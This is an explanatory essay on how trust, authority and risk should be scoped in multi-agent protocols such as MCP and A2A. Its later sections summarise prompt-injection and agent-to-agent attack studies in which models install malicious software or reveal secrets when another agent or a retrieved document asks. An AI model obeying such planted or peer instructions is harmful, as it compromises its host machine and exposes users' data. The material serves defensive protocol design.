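# Where trust should attach in multi-agent protocols: to the session, the counterparty or the whole protocol

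## Trust, sessions and counterparties in agent protocols

An agent protocol is a set of rules for the messages that software agents exchange with tools, services and one another. An agent is a program that acts for a person or organisation, called its principal. Many recent agents use a large language model (LLM) to choose their actions. When one agent buys from another or hands it a piece of work, it relies on things it cannot check at the time: that the other agent's key has not leaked, that its quote is honest, and that its model has not picked up a hostile instruction from a web page. The protocol's designer has to decide whether that trust covers one exchange, all dealings with one partner, or everyone who uses the protocol.

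### What MCP and A2A standardise

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools such as a search engine or a database. An MCP server publishes a list of the tools it offers and the inputs each one takes. The agent sends a tool's name and arguments, and the server returns a result for the model to read. The project behind the standard, Model Context Protocol (2026), reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits.

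Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, connects an agent to another agent, often one that a different company built and runs. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, stresses that the remote agent is opaque, meaning that the client cannot see its tools, memory or plans. The client first fetches the remote agent's card, a file at a fixed address that lists what the agent can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. The client then sends a message. The remote agent either answers at once or opens a task, a unit of work with its own identifier. The task passes through states such as "working" and "input required" until it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The task's output, such as a quote, an image or a document, is called an artifact.

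The two standards often work side by side. In *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, Jones and Blount (2026) imagine a restaurant manager's agent that urgently needs to order ingredients. The agent negotiates price and delivery with suppliers' agents over A2A and reads the restaurant's stock system over MCP.

A session here is one run of a protocol between named parties, with a beginning, an end and its own state. Neither standard now has an exact equivalent. In the November 2025 version of MCP, a client began with a handshake, and the server could reply with a session identifier that every later request had to carry. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that the identifier was always optional. The revision of 28 July 2026 removes both the handshake and the identifier. Each request now carries the protocol version, the client's name and its capabilities, so any copy of the server can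 answer it.

Sessions were removed for an operational reason. Model Context Protocol (2026), which announced the release candidate in May, explained that they forced operators to route a client back to the same machine or keep a shared store of session data. A server that must remember something between calls now creates an explicit handle, such as a basket_id, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument on the next call. This moves a security job from the protocol to the application, because the basket_id doesn't determine who may fill the basket and the server's author has to write that check. The maintainers also dropped a call that listed running tasks because, in their words, it "can't be scoped safely without sessions".

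The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* limits task listing by the caller's identity, so the call may return only tasks that the authenticated client has permission to see. A2A also has two identifiers that look like session markers. A task identifier covers one piece of work, and a context identifier groups related tasks and messages. The specification recommends that agents treat everything under a context identifier as one conversational session.

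The A2A Protocol guide *Life of a Task* illustrates the difference between tasks and contexts with a trip to Helsinki, in which a flight, a hotel, a snowmobile outing and a spa reservation are four tasks in one context. A finished task cannot restart, so a later change requires a new task in the same context. Agents may expire old contexts but don't have to, and an LLM agent uses the context identifier to manage its model's memory. A task therefore has a clear start and end, like a session, but the memory is tied to the context and can outlast the task. Text that arrived with the flight booking may still be in the model's input when it reserves the spa, which an attacker could exploit.

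Neither identifier confers authority. The A2A Protocol specification leaves each agent to set its own authorisation boundaries, whether by user, role, project or customer organisation. The identifiers also do not follow a piece of work along a chain of agents. In the agent networks that MuleSoft's *Using A2A Protocol in Agent Networks* documents, each broker (an agent that passes work on) generates its own pair for the requests it receives, and that pair covers only a conversation between two agents. A designer can therefore comply fully with A2A while attaching trust to the session, the counterparty or the whole protocol.

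### Three things called trust

Part of the difficulty is the word "trust". In a security argument, a trust assumption is something a party relies on without checking, and the protocol's goal could fail if it is false. If a buyer's agent takes a supplier's key from a registry, it assumes that the registry is right, and a false entry lets an impostor pose as the supplier however careful the buyer is. Designers want as few of these assumptions as possible because each is a liability, and for some protocols a program can compute the full set.

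Trust in the everyday sense is an expectation about how a partner will behave. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) describes it as a belief that the other party is able and willing to do a particular task, held by someone who stands to lose if the belief is wrong. Trust comes in degrees and depends on the task. For example, a buyer may expect a supplier to deliver flour on time but have no opinion about how it handles payment data.

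Authority is the permission one agent gives another to read, order or spend. It usually takes the form of a token, a credential that lets its holder make certain requests, normally within limits of time, number or purpose. The holder may also be able to delegate part of this authority to another agent.

Expectation and authority easily drift apart. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, trace a wide range of attacks on LLM agents to exactly this drift. An agent with permission to read email can use it to summarise meeting notes or, once hostile text has reached its model, to pull out password-reset links. The permission is the same in both cases, but the grounds for confidence in the agent have gone. Their remedy is to allow an action only when

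trust in the agent's current state ÷ risk of the action ≥ a threshold,

where the trust figure is the product of two scores, one for what the agent currently believes and one for what it intends. Well below the threshold the system refuses; in a middle band it asks a human. This is sensible in outline, but somebody has to supply the scores, and a model's momentary state is a hard thing to put a number on.

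Shi and colleagues also prove that no program can decide in advance, for every possible agent, whether that agent will stay within a fixed set of permissions. For any program M and input w, they construct an agent that simulates M on w, then deletes protected files if and only if M halts. A perfect checker of agents would therefore solve the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which no algorithm can do. Although this rules out prediction for arbitrary agents, a server can still refuse a forbidden deletion when the request arrives. If anything, the result is a reason to care about the limits of a grant, because those limits hold even when nobody can verify the agent's behaviour beforehand.

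### Three scopes, and an older version of them

The scope of trust is the set of interactions in which a trust assumption or a grant of authority holds. This scope can be a session, a counterparty or the whole protocol. An agent's counterparty is another agent that it can recognise across sessions by a lasting name or key.

| Scope | An assumption the buyer might make | Authority the buyer might grant | Marsh's nearest term |
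|---|---|---|---|
| One session | The key for this order has not leaked | A token that works for this order only | Situational trust |
| One counterparty | The supplier still has sole control of its long-term key | A token that works for all of this supplier's orders | General trust |
| The whole protocol | The registry of suppliers' keys is correct | A token that works for every supplier's orders | Basic trust |

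The terms in the last column come from Stephen Marsh's doctoral thesis of 1994, *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, which Hu and Rong count among the first computational treatments of trust. Basic trust is an agent's readiness to trust anybody, which it forms from all its past experience. General trust is its trust in one particular agent, whatever the matter at hand. Situational trust is its trust in that agent in one situation. For agents x and y and a situation α, Marsh wrote the last of these as

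T_x(y, α) = U_x(α) × I_x(α) × T̂_x(y).

U is the benefit x expects from the situation, I is how much the situation matters to x, and T̂ is x's estimate of its general trust in y. Agent x cooperates if the result exceeds a threshold, which rises with the risk x perceives and falls with the competence x perceives in y.

Marsh's model fits protocol design only loosely. A situation in his sense is a kind of dealing that can recur rather than a single run of a protocol, and basic trust is one agent's disposition, while a registry is shared infrastructure. He was also modelling what an agent believes, not what someone can access with a stolen credential. But the formula is still useful because its estimate for one situation draws on what x knows about y in general. An agent that limits its trust to single sessions still has to decide whether to open each one, and it will normally use what it remembers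 of the counterparty.

### Evidence is a separate choice

Hu and Rong sort an agent's grounds for trusting another agent into six models. A *brief* is a verifiable credential, typically signed by a third party, such as a food-safety certificate. A *claim* is the agent's own description of itself, such as A2A's agent card. *Proof* is cryptographic evidence of what the agent did or what code it ran. *Stake* is money the agent forfeits if caught misbehaving, and *reputation* is the record left by its earlier partners. *Constraint* is a technical limit on what the agent can do, which Hu and Rong note is a substitute for trust.

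Each trust model can fail in its own way. A certificate can remain valid after an agent stops behaving well. A signature on an agent card protects the card from tampering, but the card's contents may still be false. A proof can show that an agent followed its policy even when the policy was harmful. Stakes deter misconduct only if someone detects it, and a good reputation is little help if an attacker manipulates the agent during the conversation. Hu and Rong conclude that no single model is enough. They would require proof and stake before high-impact actions, with credentials and reputation in support. They base this ranking on an analysis of designs, so it is best read as informed engineering judgement.

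None of this determines the scope of trust. A supplier can provide stake as a deposit for one order, a standing deposit for all its orders with one buyer, or a share of a common pool that any participant may claim against. Reputation is less flexible, since a party that exists for only one session has no history. Even so, a buyer can grant a supplier authority for a single order based on its two-year record, using evidence about the counterparty to support a grant limited to one session.

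### Six sessions and a stolen token

Suppose a buyer's agent, A, deals with three suppliers' agents, B, C and D. A has two open sessions with each, one per order, for six in total. In every session, the supplier's agent presents a token to A in order to read the delivery details and submit invoices. An attacker steals the token that B uses in its second session, and nothing else leaks.

Assume that a token opens everything within its scope. If A issues a token per session, a thief who steals one gets into one session. If A issues a token per counterparty, the thief gets into both of B's orders, because they share a token. If a single token works across the whole protocol, the thief gets into all six sessions. With n counterparties and m sessions each, the thief gets into 1, m or nm sessions respectively. For 50 suppliers with ten open orders each, that is 1, 10 or 500.

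These figures measure how much access a leaked token gives, not how much harm would result. If B's second order is worth £90,000 and the other five are worth £1,000 each, even the narrowest token exposes £90,000 out of £95,000. The figures also assume that only one token leaks. An attacker with full access to B's computer may well find the token for B's first session in the same folder, and then a token per session protects no better than a token per counterparty. Real tokens often expire or carry spending limits, which reduce the exposure under all three designs.

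The count also doesn't cover most of what A's owner will want to know the next day. A compromise is an event that leaves a party, its keys or its model's context under an attacker's influence. Three tests of a design come from asking what happens around a compromise.

The first is failure localisation, which has two parts. Containment means keeping the effects of a failure inside a known set of interactions. Attribution means identifying the party and the step that caused it. A design can achieve one without the other. For example, A may block every further request that comes with B's token without knowing whether B or a thief sent the false invoice.

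A guarantee is compositional if a property proved of each part separately still holds when the parts run together. Many properties are not compositional. For example, if A has £10,000 to spend and caps each session at £3,000, six sessions can each stay within the cap and still commit £18,000 in total, even without an attacker.

The last stage is recovery, the return to a state in which the protocol's guarantees hold again after a compromise. Cancelling B's token stops new requests from the thief, but it does not bring back money that A has already paid out or remove a sentence that the thief planted in the context of A's model. That sentence may continue to influence orders with C and D.

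## How to find out what a protocol has to trust

A designer who wants to limit an assumption to a session or a counterparty first has to know which assumptions the protocol needs. Standard protocol verifiers such as ProVerif, Tamarin and CPSA check whether a protocol meets a goal under a given list of assumptions. If it does, those assumptions are sufficient, but many of them may be unnecessary, and the verifier doesn't show this.

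*Trust a Few* (Mittal and Thakkar, 2026) shows how to compute the shortest lists of what a protocol has to trust. Its motivating example is Kerberos, a widely used system for logging in to network services. In 2005 researchers found a flaw in PKINIT, the public-key extension of Kerberos: a dishonest user could relay another client's request to the authentication server under their own name and learn the session keys. The researchers proposed adding the client's identity to the server's signature, but the people writing the standard wanted to keep the message format and proposed a keyed hash of the client's request instead. A verifier confirms in seconds that both repairs stop the attack, so the argument was about what each one relied on. The answer affects cost, since protecting a key may mean fitting a secure chip to every device.

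### From a goal to its attacks

A security goal is an if-then statement: if certain steps took place and certain assumptions hold, then certain other steps took place too. Guttman gave such statements a formal language in *Security Theorems via Model Theory* (2009), which covers both authentication and secrecy. Mittal and Thakkar split the "if" part in two:

situation and trust ⇒ conclusion.

The situation specifies the run being analyzed, for example one in which B has completed a session with A. The trust is the set of assumptions added to the situation, chosen from a finite list. Each assumption is one of three kinds: a key has not leaked, a value is fresh (it enters the run at a single point, so no earlier session used it), or a channel is authentic or confidential. The attacker controls the network, so it can read, block, redirect and replay any message. It can also use any key it holds,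 but it cannot break the encryption.

An *attack* is a run that fits the situation and violates the conclusion when nothing is assumed. The *stopping set* of an attack contains every candidate that would rule out that run by itself. An attack is *minimal* if no other attack has a stopping set strictly inside its own.

A trust is sufficient exactly when it contains at least one member of every minimal attack's stopping set. A trust fails only if some attack survives it, and an attack survives only if the trust contains nothing from its stopping set. Only the minimal attacks need checking, because a trust that contains a member of one set also contains a member of every larger set that includes it. Mathematicians call a set that shares a member with every set in a family a *hitting set* of the family. The weakest sufficient trusts are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the minimal attacks'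 stopping sets, meaning those from which no member can be dropped.

The one premise the argument needs is that if two assumptions together rule out a run, at least one of them rules it out alone. Mittal and Thakkar prove this for their three kinds of candidate, and anyone who adds another kind has to prove it again.

### A signed challenge and three attacks on it

Suppose B, a supplier's agent, wants to be sure that it has just heard from A, the buyer's agent. B sends a number N as a challenge, and A signs it together with both names:

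B → A: N
A → B: sig_A(N, A, B)

B accepts if the signature verifies under A's public key. The goal is to ensure that A answered B on this same N after B sent it. The candidate assumptions are that A's signing key has not leaked, that B's signing key has not leaked, and that N is fresh.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Assumptions that would each stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgery | Signs B's challenge with A's stolen key | A's key |
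| Replay | Returns a signature that A made in an earlier session, when B used the same N | Freshness of N |
| Double forgery | Forges A's answer to B, and in another session forges B's answer to A | A's key; B's key |

In the replay, A did sign N for B, but it did so before B sent its new challenge, so the answer is not recent. No key has leaked, so protecting keys would not prevent the replay.

The double forgery uses both stolen keys, so protecting either one prevents it. But protecting B's key doesn't prevent the plain forgery, which needs only A's key. Someone who looked only at the double forgery might wrongly conclude that protecting either key is enough for B's goal. The session in which A accepts a forged answer doesn't affect what B believes. Because {A's key, B's key} contains {A's key}, the double forgery is not minimal and can be discarded.

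That leaves {A's key} and {freshness of N}. Every hitting set must contain both members, and nothing else is needed. The weakest trust is therefore

{A's key has not leaked, N is fresh}.

B's own key doesn't have to be safe for this goal, which is useful to know if protecting it costs money. If A wanted the same assurance about B, B's key would have to be safe. The names inside the signature also matter, because an attacker might send B's challenge back to B and get B to sign it. B would then sign the names in the wrong order and would later reject its own signature.

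### When either of two keys will do

In a variant of the protocol, two layers of encryption replace the signature. A and B share two secret keys, k₁ and k₂. A encrypts N and both names under k₁, then encrypts the result under k₂. An attacker needs both keys to forge the answer, so keeping either one secret prevents forgery. The replay works as before.

The minimal attacks now have the stopping sets {k₁, k₂} and {N}, where k₁ and k₂ stand for the assumptions that those keys have not leaked, and N for the assumption that N is fresh. The minimal hitting sets are {k₁, N} and {k₂, N}. Neither contains the other, so neither is weaker. Their intersection, {N}, is not sufficient, because an attacker with both keys can still forge the answer.

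A protocol has a single weakest trust exactly when each minimal attack has only one assumption that stops it. This condition must be limited to minimal attacks. The double forgery above is not minimal and has two assumptions that stop it, yet the signed protocol has only one weakest trust.

Rowe, Guttman and Liskov encountered this problem in *Measuring protocol strength with security goals* (2016). They had solved the forward version, which fixes the assumptions and looks for the strongest goal that the protocol achieves. CPSA searches for all the minimal runs that fit the assumptions, and if the search ends, the strongest goal is that one of those runs took place. The protocol achieves any goal that follows logically from that statement, as Ramsdell explained in *Deducing Security Goals From Shape Analysis Sentences* (2012). The reverse question fixes the goal and looks for the weakest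 assumptions. Rowe and his co-authors noticed that it need not have a single answer. They knew of no tool for the "impoverish-as-possible" reasoning it required and left it to future research.

Mittal and Thakkar trace the difficulty to grammar. The formal language allows "or" in the conclusion of a goal but not among its assumptions. With assumptions such as "k₁ or k₂ has not leaked", every goal has exactly one weakest trust. Here it is

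N and (k₁ or k₂),

which is the same condition as (k₁ and N) or (k₂ and N). This settles the question for assumptions about keys, values and channels. Rowe, Guttman and Liskov had also asked about assumptions on which roles ran and with what parameters, and that part remains open.

Sometimes no amount of trust is enough. The attack on the original PKINIT needs no leaked key and no stale value, so when the candidates are keys and fresh values, its stopping set is empty and no choice of candidates can hit it. The designer then has to repair the protocol or find a different kind of assumption, because guarding the keys more carefully would not stop the attack.

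### Computing the answer

The minimal attacks are not known at the start, so the method finds them one at a time. It first calls the verifier with no assumptions. If the verifier returns an attack, the method finds that attack's stopping set by adding further assumptions and checking whether the attack is still possible. It then computes the minimal hitting sets of all the stopping sets found so far and tests them. It ends when they all pass.

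For the signed challenge, this can take three calls to the verifier. With no assumptions, the verifier finds the forgery, so A's key goes on the list. With A's key assumed safe, it finds the replay, so freshness goes on the list. With both assumptions, the goal holds. A single run of a verifier such as CPSA would have missed the replay, because CPSA adds an earlier honest session only when needed to explain a message that the attacker could not have made, and an attacker with A's key can make the signature.

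Deciding whether some trust of at most k assumptions suffices is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large instance quickly. The proof extends the two-key trick. For any family of sets, we can build a protocol that has one answer per set, encrypted in layers, with one key for each member of the set. Forging an answer takes all of its keys, so protecting any one of them prevents the forgery. The smallest sufficient trust is therefore the smallest set that shares a member with every set in the family. This is called a minimum hitting set, and finding one is a classic NP-hard problem.

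The number of assumptions is a poor measure of how hard they are to meet, since a secure hardware channel and a fresh random number each count as one. Mittal and Thakkar therefore compute all the weakest trusts and leave a designer to judge later how hard each is to meet.

They tested the method on 18 goals across ten protocols and their variants, using CPSA for 13 goals and their own bounded analyser for the other five. Ten goals had a single weakest trust that was sufficient, two had several and six had none. Four of the six failures came from known attacks, and in each case the repaired protocol did have a sufficient trust. Only one goal needed every candidate on its list. The blanket assumption that all honest keys are safe and all random values are fresh is therefore stronger than most of these goals need. The comparison somewhat understates what the goals need, however, because where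 a protocol's model already declared a value fresh, that freshness was taken as given and could not appear in the answer.

All 18 answers matched an exhaustive check of every combination of assumptions. That check used the same verifier, so it would catch a mistake in the search but not one in the verifier. Mittal and Thakkar also wrote all 13 of the CPSA goals. The protocols had two to six candidate assumptions, so at most 64 combinations, too few for the search to have much advantage. On nine of the 13 CPSA goals, trying small sets first was faster. In synthetic tests with up to 80 candidates, the search made the number of calls predicted by the theory, but those tests replaced the verifier with a simple check on sets. It is still unknown how the method performs on a large real protocol.

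### Which scope each assumption has

Mittal and Thakkar do not sort assumptions by scope. Sorting them this way is an interpretation of their result, but a fairly direct one, because each candidate names a particular key, value or channel.

In the signed challenge, reusing N affects one session, because an attacker who has the old signature can complete the session in which B repeats the number. Theft of A's signing key affects one counterparty, because the thief can answer every challenge B sends to A. Theft of a certifying authority's key affects everyone, because the thief can attach a false key to any name. Most protocols will need assumptions of more than one scope, and even this two-message example needs one about the session and one about the counterparty.

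The example has no certifying authority only because it assumes that B knows A's public key. A real supplier's agent has to get that key from somewhere. The Denning–Sacco protocol, in which a key server issues signed certificates, shows how easily an analysis can miss this step. The key server's own key was on the list of candidates, but the computed answer left it out because the goal seemed to need only A's key. Mittal and Thakkar explain that this is an artefact of CPSA's model, which derives a public key directly from its owner's name and so makes the certificates redundant. A designer who took the output at face value would drop the assumption about the key server's key, the only one on which every participant depends.

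The scope of a key also depends on whose dealings one counts. In the repaired PKINIT, as Mittal and Thakkar model it, a client that wants to authenticate the server needs only the server's key to be safe, not its own. To that client, the server is one counterparty, but the server deals with many clients, and a leak of its key would expose them all. Otway–Rees, an older protocol that relies on a shared server, needs three assumptions when A and B are distinct parties: the key A shares with the server is safe, the key B shares with the server is safe, and B's random value is fresh. The method treats the safety of the two keys as separate assumptions about separate parties, but the server holds both keys, so one break-in there could falsify both assumptions.

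When there are several weakest trusts, the designer may be able to choose the scope. Suppose that in the two-key protocol only A and B hold k₁, while every member of a marketplace holds k₂. Forging A's answer still takes both keys, so B can meet its goal by trusting that either one stays secret. Two parties must protect k₁, while any careless member can leak k₂. Neither choice ranks above the other mathematically, but with 50 suppliers in the marketplace, k₁ is clearly the safer one.

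What a protocol has to trust also depends on the number of sessions. When Mittal and Thakkar removed the earlier completed session from their analysis of the signed challenge, B no longer had to assume that N was fresh, because the attacker had nothing to replay. So B needs this assumption only because it deals with A more than once.

Their analysis of Needham–Schroeder, an early public-key authentication protocol, shows a similar effect with channels. When each role ran once, an authentic channel from A to B was sufficient. When each role could run twice, the goal also required either A's key to be safe or an authentic channel from B to A. A confidential channel from B to A was sufficient in both cases. With three runs per role, the analysis hit its ten-minute limit, so nobody knows whether the answer changes again. A designer who analyses only one session may well underestimate what the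 protocol has to trust.

### What the method leaves out

When the bounded analyser finds that a trust is sufficient, the result holds only for the sessions it searched. CPSA has no such limit when its search finishes, as it did on every goal tested, but its answers still apply only to the situation described and the candidates listed. The method also assumes perfect encryption and excludes Diffie–Hellman key exchange, on which most modern secure connections rely. It leaves out injective agreement, the stronger requirement that each of B's sessions match a different session of A's. An agent that handles payments will usually want this so that one approval cannot count twice. The candidates also cannot describe a key that leaks only after a session has ended. Two protocols that share a key may need more trust together than they do separately, and the paper has a separate theorem for that case.

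There is a larger gap for agents built on LLMs. Suppose A's key is safe and N is fresh, so B correctly concludes that it is talking to A. But A's model has read a hostile web page, and the order it sends contains an instruction for B's model to disclose its other customers' prices. Every assumption still holds, and the protocol meets its goal because A did answer B's challenge. If A also signs the order, the signature proves that the harmful instruction came from A.

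A more ambitious goal could be that B's model never acts on an instruction hidden in a message. The attack just described would then have an empty stopping set, because it involves no leaked key, stale value or tampering with a channel. The method would give the same result as it did for the original PKINIT, which is that no assumption of these kinds is enough.

A designer could add a new candidate assumption, such as "A's context contains no hostile text". But a verifier can't test whether a passage will mislead a model in the way it can tell from a run whether a key leaked or a number was repeated. The assumption would also be awkwardly broad. A's context may hold text from its dealings with C and D, or from any page it has read, so B would be relying on parties it has never dealt with.

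## Trust shared by every participant in the protocol

In some protocols, every participant must rely on the same assumption, even participants that never deal with one another. The most precise example comes from distributed computing, where a group of machines must agree even though some may be broken or hostile.

### A limit on the number of faulty members

Suppose A and the three suppliers' agents, B, C and D, each keep a copy of a shared order book. They have to settle whether order 17 stands or is void, and all the honest agents must end up with the same answer. One of the four may have a Byzantine fault, meaning that it can behave arbitrarily and, for example, tell A one thing and B another. Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in 1980 that n parties can be sure of agreeing despite f Byzantine faults only if

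n ≥ 3f + 1.

The requirement that n > 3f comes from counting votes. Each of the n agents votes once and accepts an answer when enough matching votes reach it. The f faulty agents may never vote, so an agent has to act on n − f votes. Any two groups of n − f agents share at least n − 2f members. If two honest agents accepted opposite answers, every shared member must have voted both ways, which only a faulty agent would do. This is impossible if the groups share more than f members, because at least one of them must be honest. The protocol therefore needs n − 2f > f, or n > 3f.

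With n = 4 and f = 1, an agent needs three matching votes. Suppose D is hostile and votes "void" to A but "stands" to B. A can accept "void" only if at least two honest agents voted for it, and B can accept "stands" only if another two voted for that. A and B therefore can't accept different results, because there are only three honest agents. If the honest agents are split two to one at first, D can stay silent and leave everyone short of three matching votes, so a full protocol adds further rounds to reach a decision.

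With three agents, two matching votes must be enough, since the third agent may stay silent. If C is hostile, it can send "void" to A and "stands" to B. If A and B had each voted the same way as the message they received, they accept opposite answers. Digital signatures loosen the bound when every message arrives within a known time. On the internet, where agents can't tell a slow agent from a silent one, the bound holds even with signatures.

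Now suppose that C and D are both hostile in the group of four. They vote "void" to A and "stands" to B, so A counts three votes for "void" and B counts three for "stands", each including its own. Both have followed the rule, but their order books contradict each other. This can happen to B even if it has never traded with C or D. Once the faults exceed the threshold, the proof no longer guarantees agreement for the group or any smaller part of it. Agreement may still hold, because the hostile agents might not exploit their votes.

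The number of faults a group can tolerate grows slowly with its size. Groups of four, five or six members can tolerate one fault, seven can tolerate two, and 100 can tolerate 33. Every member also relies on the same fault limit, f, unlike in later designs where each party chooses its own assumptions about who may fail.

The threshold is hard to apply to an open market of agents. If anyone can register, an attacker can add 34 agents to a group of 67 honest ones and break the guarantee, since 101 members tolerate only 33 faults. Faults may also occur together. If 100 suppliers' agents run on the same language model, a text that misleads one may well mislead them all. Agents can also agree on something false, such as a price that B misquoted to all four of them.

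### Any authority, any website

A browser that connects to a website needs the site's public key. It gets the key from a certificate, a statement signed by a certificate authority that the key belongs to the site. Browser makers ship a list of authorities they recognise, and in the basic system any authority on the list can issue a certificate for any site.

This common assumption tolerates no faults. A false certificate from each authority is a separate minimal attack, in the sense described earlier, and only the safety of that authority's key would stop it. The weakest sufficient trust for a single website therefore includes the key of every authority on the list. If there were 100 authorities and each had an independent 1% chance of a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

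A breach of this kind happened at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, in 2011. The official investigation, Fox-IT's *Black Tulip* (2012), found that an intruder entered DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June and reached the part of the network with the certificate servers on 1 July. The intruder issued the first false certificate on 10 July and compromised all eight certificate servers. Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out more, because someone had tampered with the logs, which were on the same servers.

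An attacker used one certificate, which covered Google's subdomains, to intercept traffic between Google and its users. Fox-IT counted 298,140 internet addresses from which browsers had checked with DigiNotar whether this certificate was still valid, 95% of them in Iran. This is only a rough guide to the number of people, since several users can share an address and some older browsers did not make this check. Most of these users had probably never heard of DigiNotar.

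DigiNotar discovered some of the false certificates on 19 July, after a broken routine check started working again. It revoked the ones it knew about and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the intrusion, but it had not revoked the Google certificate. *Operation Black Tulip*, by the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, criticises DigiNotar for not immediately reporting the attack to its customers or the authorities. The public learned of it on 28 August, 40 days after DigiNotar's discovery, when a Gmail user in Iran posted a warning from the Chrome browser.

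Chrome caught the false certificate because it used an extra check for Google's own sites called pinning, which accepts only keys or authorities specified in advance for a particular site. This rule about one counterparty exposed a failure of the general rule, which was to accept any certificate with a valid signature from a recognised authority. Browsers without pinning would have accepted the false certificate.

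The response was then fairly quick. DigiNotar revoked the Google certificate on 29 August. On 3 September the Dutch government withdrew its trust in the company, and most of the browser makers that still trusted it then did the same. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September.

The breach also harmed honest customers. The intruder could have made certificates identical to genuine ones, including their serial numbers, except for the key. Fox-IT therefore concluded that nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected authorities. Lawyers, notaries and ministries had to replace theirs, although the Dutch tax administration kept some in use with additional safeguards. An agent marketplace with one registry of suppliers' keys would face the same choice after a breach, because it might have no way to tell false entries from true ones.

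### Agents that obey other agents

LLM agents on one platform often share an unwritten assumption that a request from another agent is safe to carry out. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes hierarchies in which agents execute a coordinating agent's instructions without independently checking them. Evidence about this habit is recent. In March 2025, *A Survey on Trustworthy LLM Agents* (2025) found no research focused strictly on evaluating the trustworthiness of interactions between agents.

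A few months later, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, used three set-ups to test whether 18 models would install malicious software on the machine that hosted them. In the first, the user typed the instruction to install it. In the second, the instruction was hidden in a document that the agent retrieved while answering an innocent question. In the third, the agent that read the hidden text had no access to a command line, so it asked a second agent, which did, to run the command.

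They wrote six versions of the malicious prompt and tried each up to three times. Their standard was strict: they classed a model as vulnerable if even one attempt succeeded. The last column below uses their detailed results to count each model-prompt pair separately.

| Where the instruction came from | Vulnerable models | Model and prompt pairs where the attack worked |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 17 of 18 | About 74% |
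| A retrieved document | 15 of 18 | About 58% |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 | About 81% |

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models apply weaker safeguards to requests from other agents. In the most striking case, a version of Llama 4 refused all six prompts from the user and all six from the document but ran the software for four of the six when another agent asked. Claude 4 Sonnet ran it for one prompt when the user asked and four when an agent did. But Llama 4 was the only model that always refused the user, and some models became slightly less compliant in the two-agent set-up, such as a version of DeepSeek that dropped from six prompts to four.

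The comparison also changes more than the sender. The user's prompt surrounded the command with aggressive text that told the model to act immediately and not ask for permission, while the second agent received the bare command. A model might refuse the first message because the wording looks suspicious and accept the second because it looks like routine work. The second agent's instructions also told it that other agents would call on it to complete operations. To isolate the effect of the sender, an experiment would have to use the same message and instructions and change only who sent the message.

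A follow-up test with three of the models suggests that limiting an agent's authority can help even when trust is misplaced. When the second agent had only a simple network-test tool, it passed on the address the tool needed and ignored the malicious part, so the attack failed. When its tool could also start other programs, the attack worked on all three models. All the models date from July 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to newer ones.

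The scope of trust matters because a compromised agent can pass an attack on to others. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* cites an experiment in which a hostile image given to one agent spread through repeated exchanges to more than a million others. The attacker didn't need access to the channels between agents, because each compromised agent sent the image on in its ordinary messages.

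### How much an agent reveals to a partner it trusts

*The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) studied disclosure rather than obedience. It paired an agent that held a secret with one that wanted help, in 1,488 conversations across 19 scenes set in a company, a deep-sea expedition and a Mars colony. In one scene, a gold warehouse is on fire, and an employee named Jay asks the manager for the password so he can help move the gold. The prompt tells the manager either that it doesn't trust Jay at all or that it trusts him very much.

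The experiment assigned these attitudes trust levels of 0.1 and 0.9, with a default of 0.5. Each level is a label for an instruction, so the experiment measured how models respond when told how much to trust a partner, not trust they had formed from experience.

Their main measure, the over-exposure rate, is the share of conversations in which the agent revealed more than the task required:

over-exposure rate = conversations that revealed too much ÷ all conversations.

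The other measure, authorisation drift, is the variance of this rate across the three trust levels. For GPT, the rates were 0.05, 0.34 and 0.41, with a mean of 0.27. The average squared distance from that mean is 0.0243. Despite its name, the measure shows how strongly disclosure depends on the stated level of trust, not any change in permissions. It would be the same if disclosure fell as trust rose.

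| Model | Low trust | Default | High trust | Authorisation drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.0243 |
| DeepSeek | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.0268 |
| Qwen | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.0310 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.0783 |

All four models revealed more as trust rose. Llama-3-8B, a small model, changed most, with excessive disclosure rising from 5% of conversations to 71%. The default column is perhaps the most relevant to a designer, because the models disclosed too much in 22% to 42% of conversations without being told to trust their partner highly.

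The software that ran the conversations also mattered. The figures above come from the AgentScope framework. When DeepSeek ran under another framework, AutoGen, the rate was 0.38 at low trust and rose to 0.56. A prompt that tells an agent to distrust its partner therefore provides weak protection. Xu and colleagues rank a third framework, LangGraph, as the most sensitive to trust, with a drift of 0.0296. But its rates were 0.26, 0.46 and 0.47, and the formula that reproduces their other figures gives a drift of only about 0.009 for those rates.

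The result about disclosure is more convincing than the paradox in the title, which also requires trust to improve performance. Xu and colleagues say that Llama-3-8B's task success rose to 0.71 at high trust, but that number and the lower ones they quote with it are the model's over-exposure rates, so they have not shown the gain separately. Their strict standard also counts any disclosure of sensitive information as excessive, even when it may be sensible, such as giving a trusted employee the password in the burning warehouse.

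They tested two defences. The first split the secret among several agents, so that a number of them had to combine their shares to recover it. This cut Llama-3-8B's rate at high trust from 0.71 to 0.38 but raised it at low trust from 0.05 to 0.15, partly because the measure counted the extra messages as slight exposure. The second added a guardian agent that checked replies before they were sent, which cut the rate at high trust to 0.36.

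The study shows that agents tend to tell a partner more when they trust it more. It varied the strength of trust but not its scope, and each conversation began with cleared memory, so it can't show whether limiting trust to one session would have kept a leak from affecting other sessions or partners.

### Good conduct and accuracy

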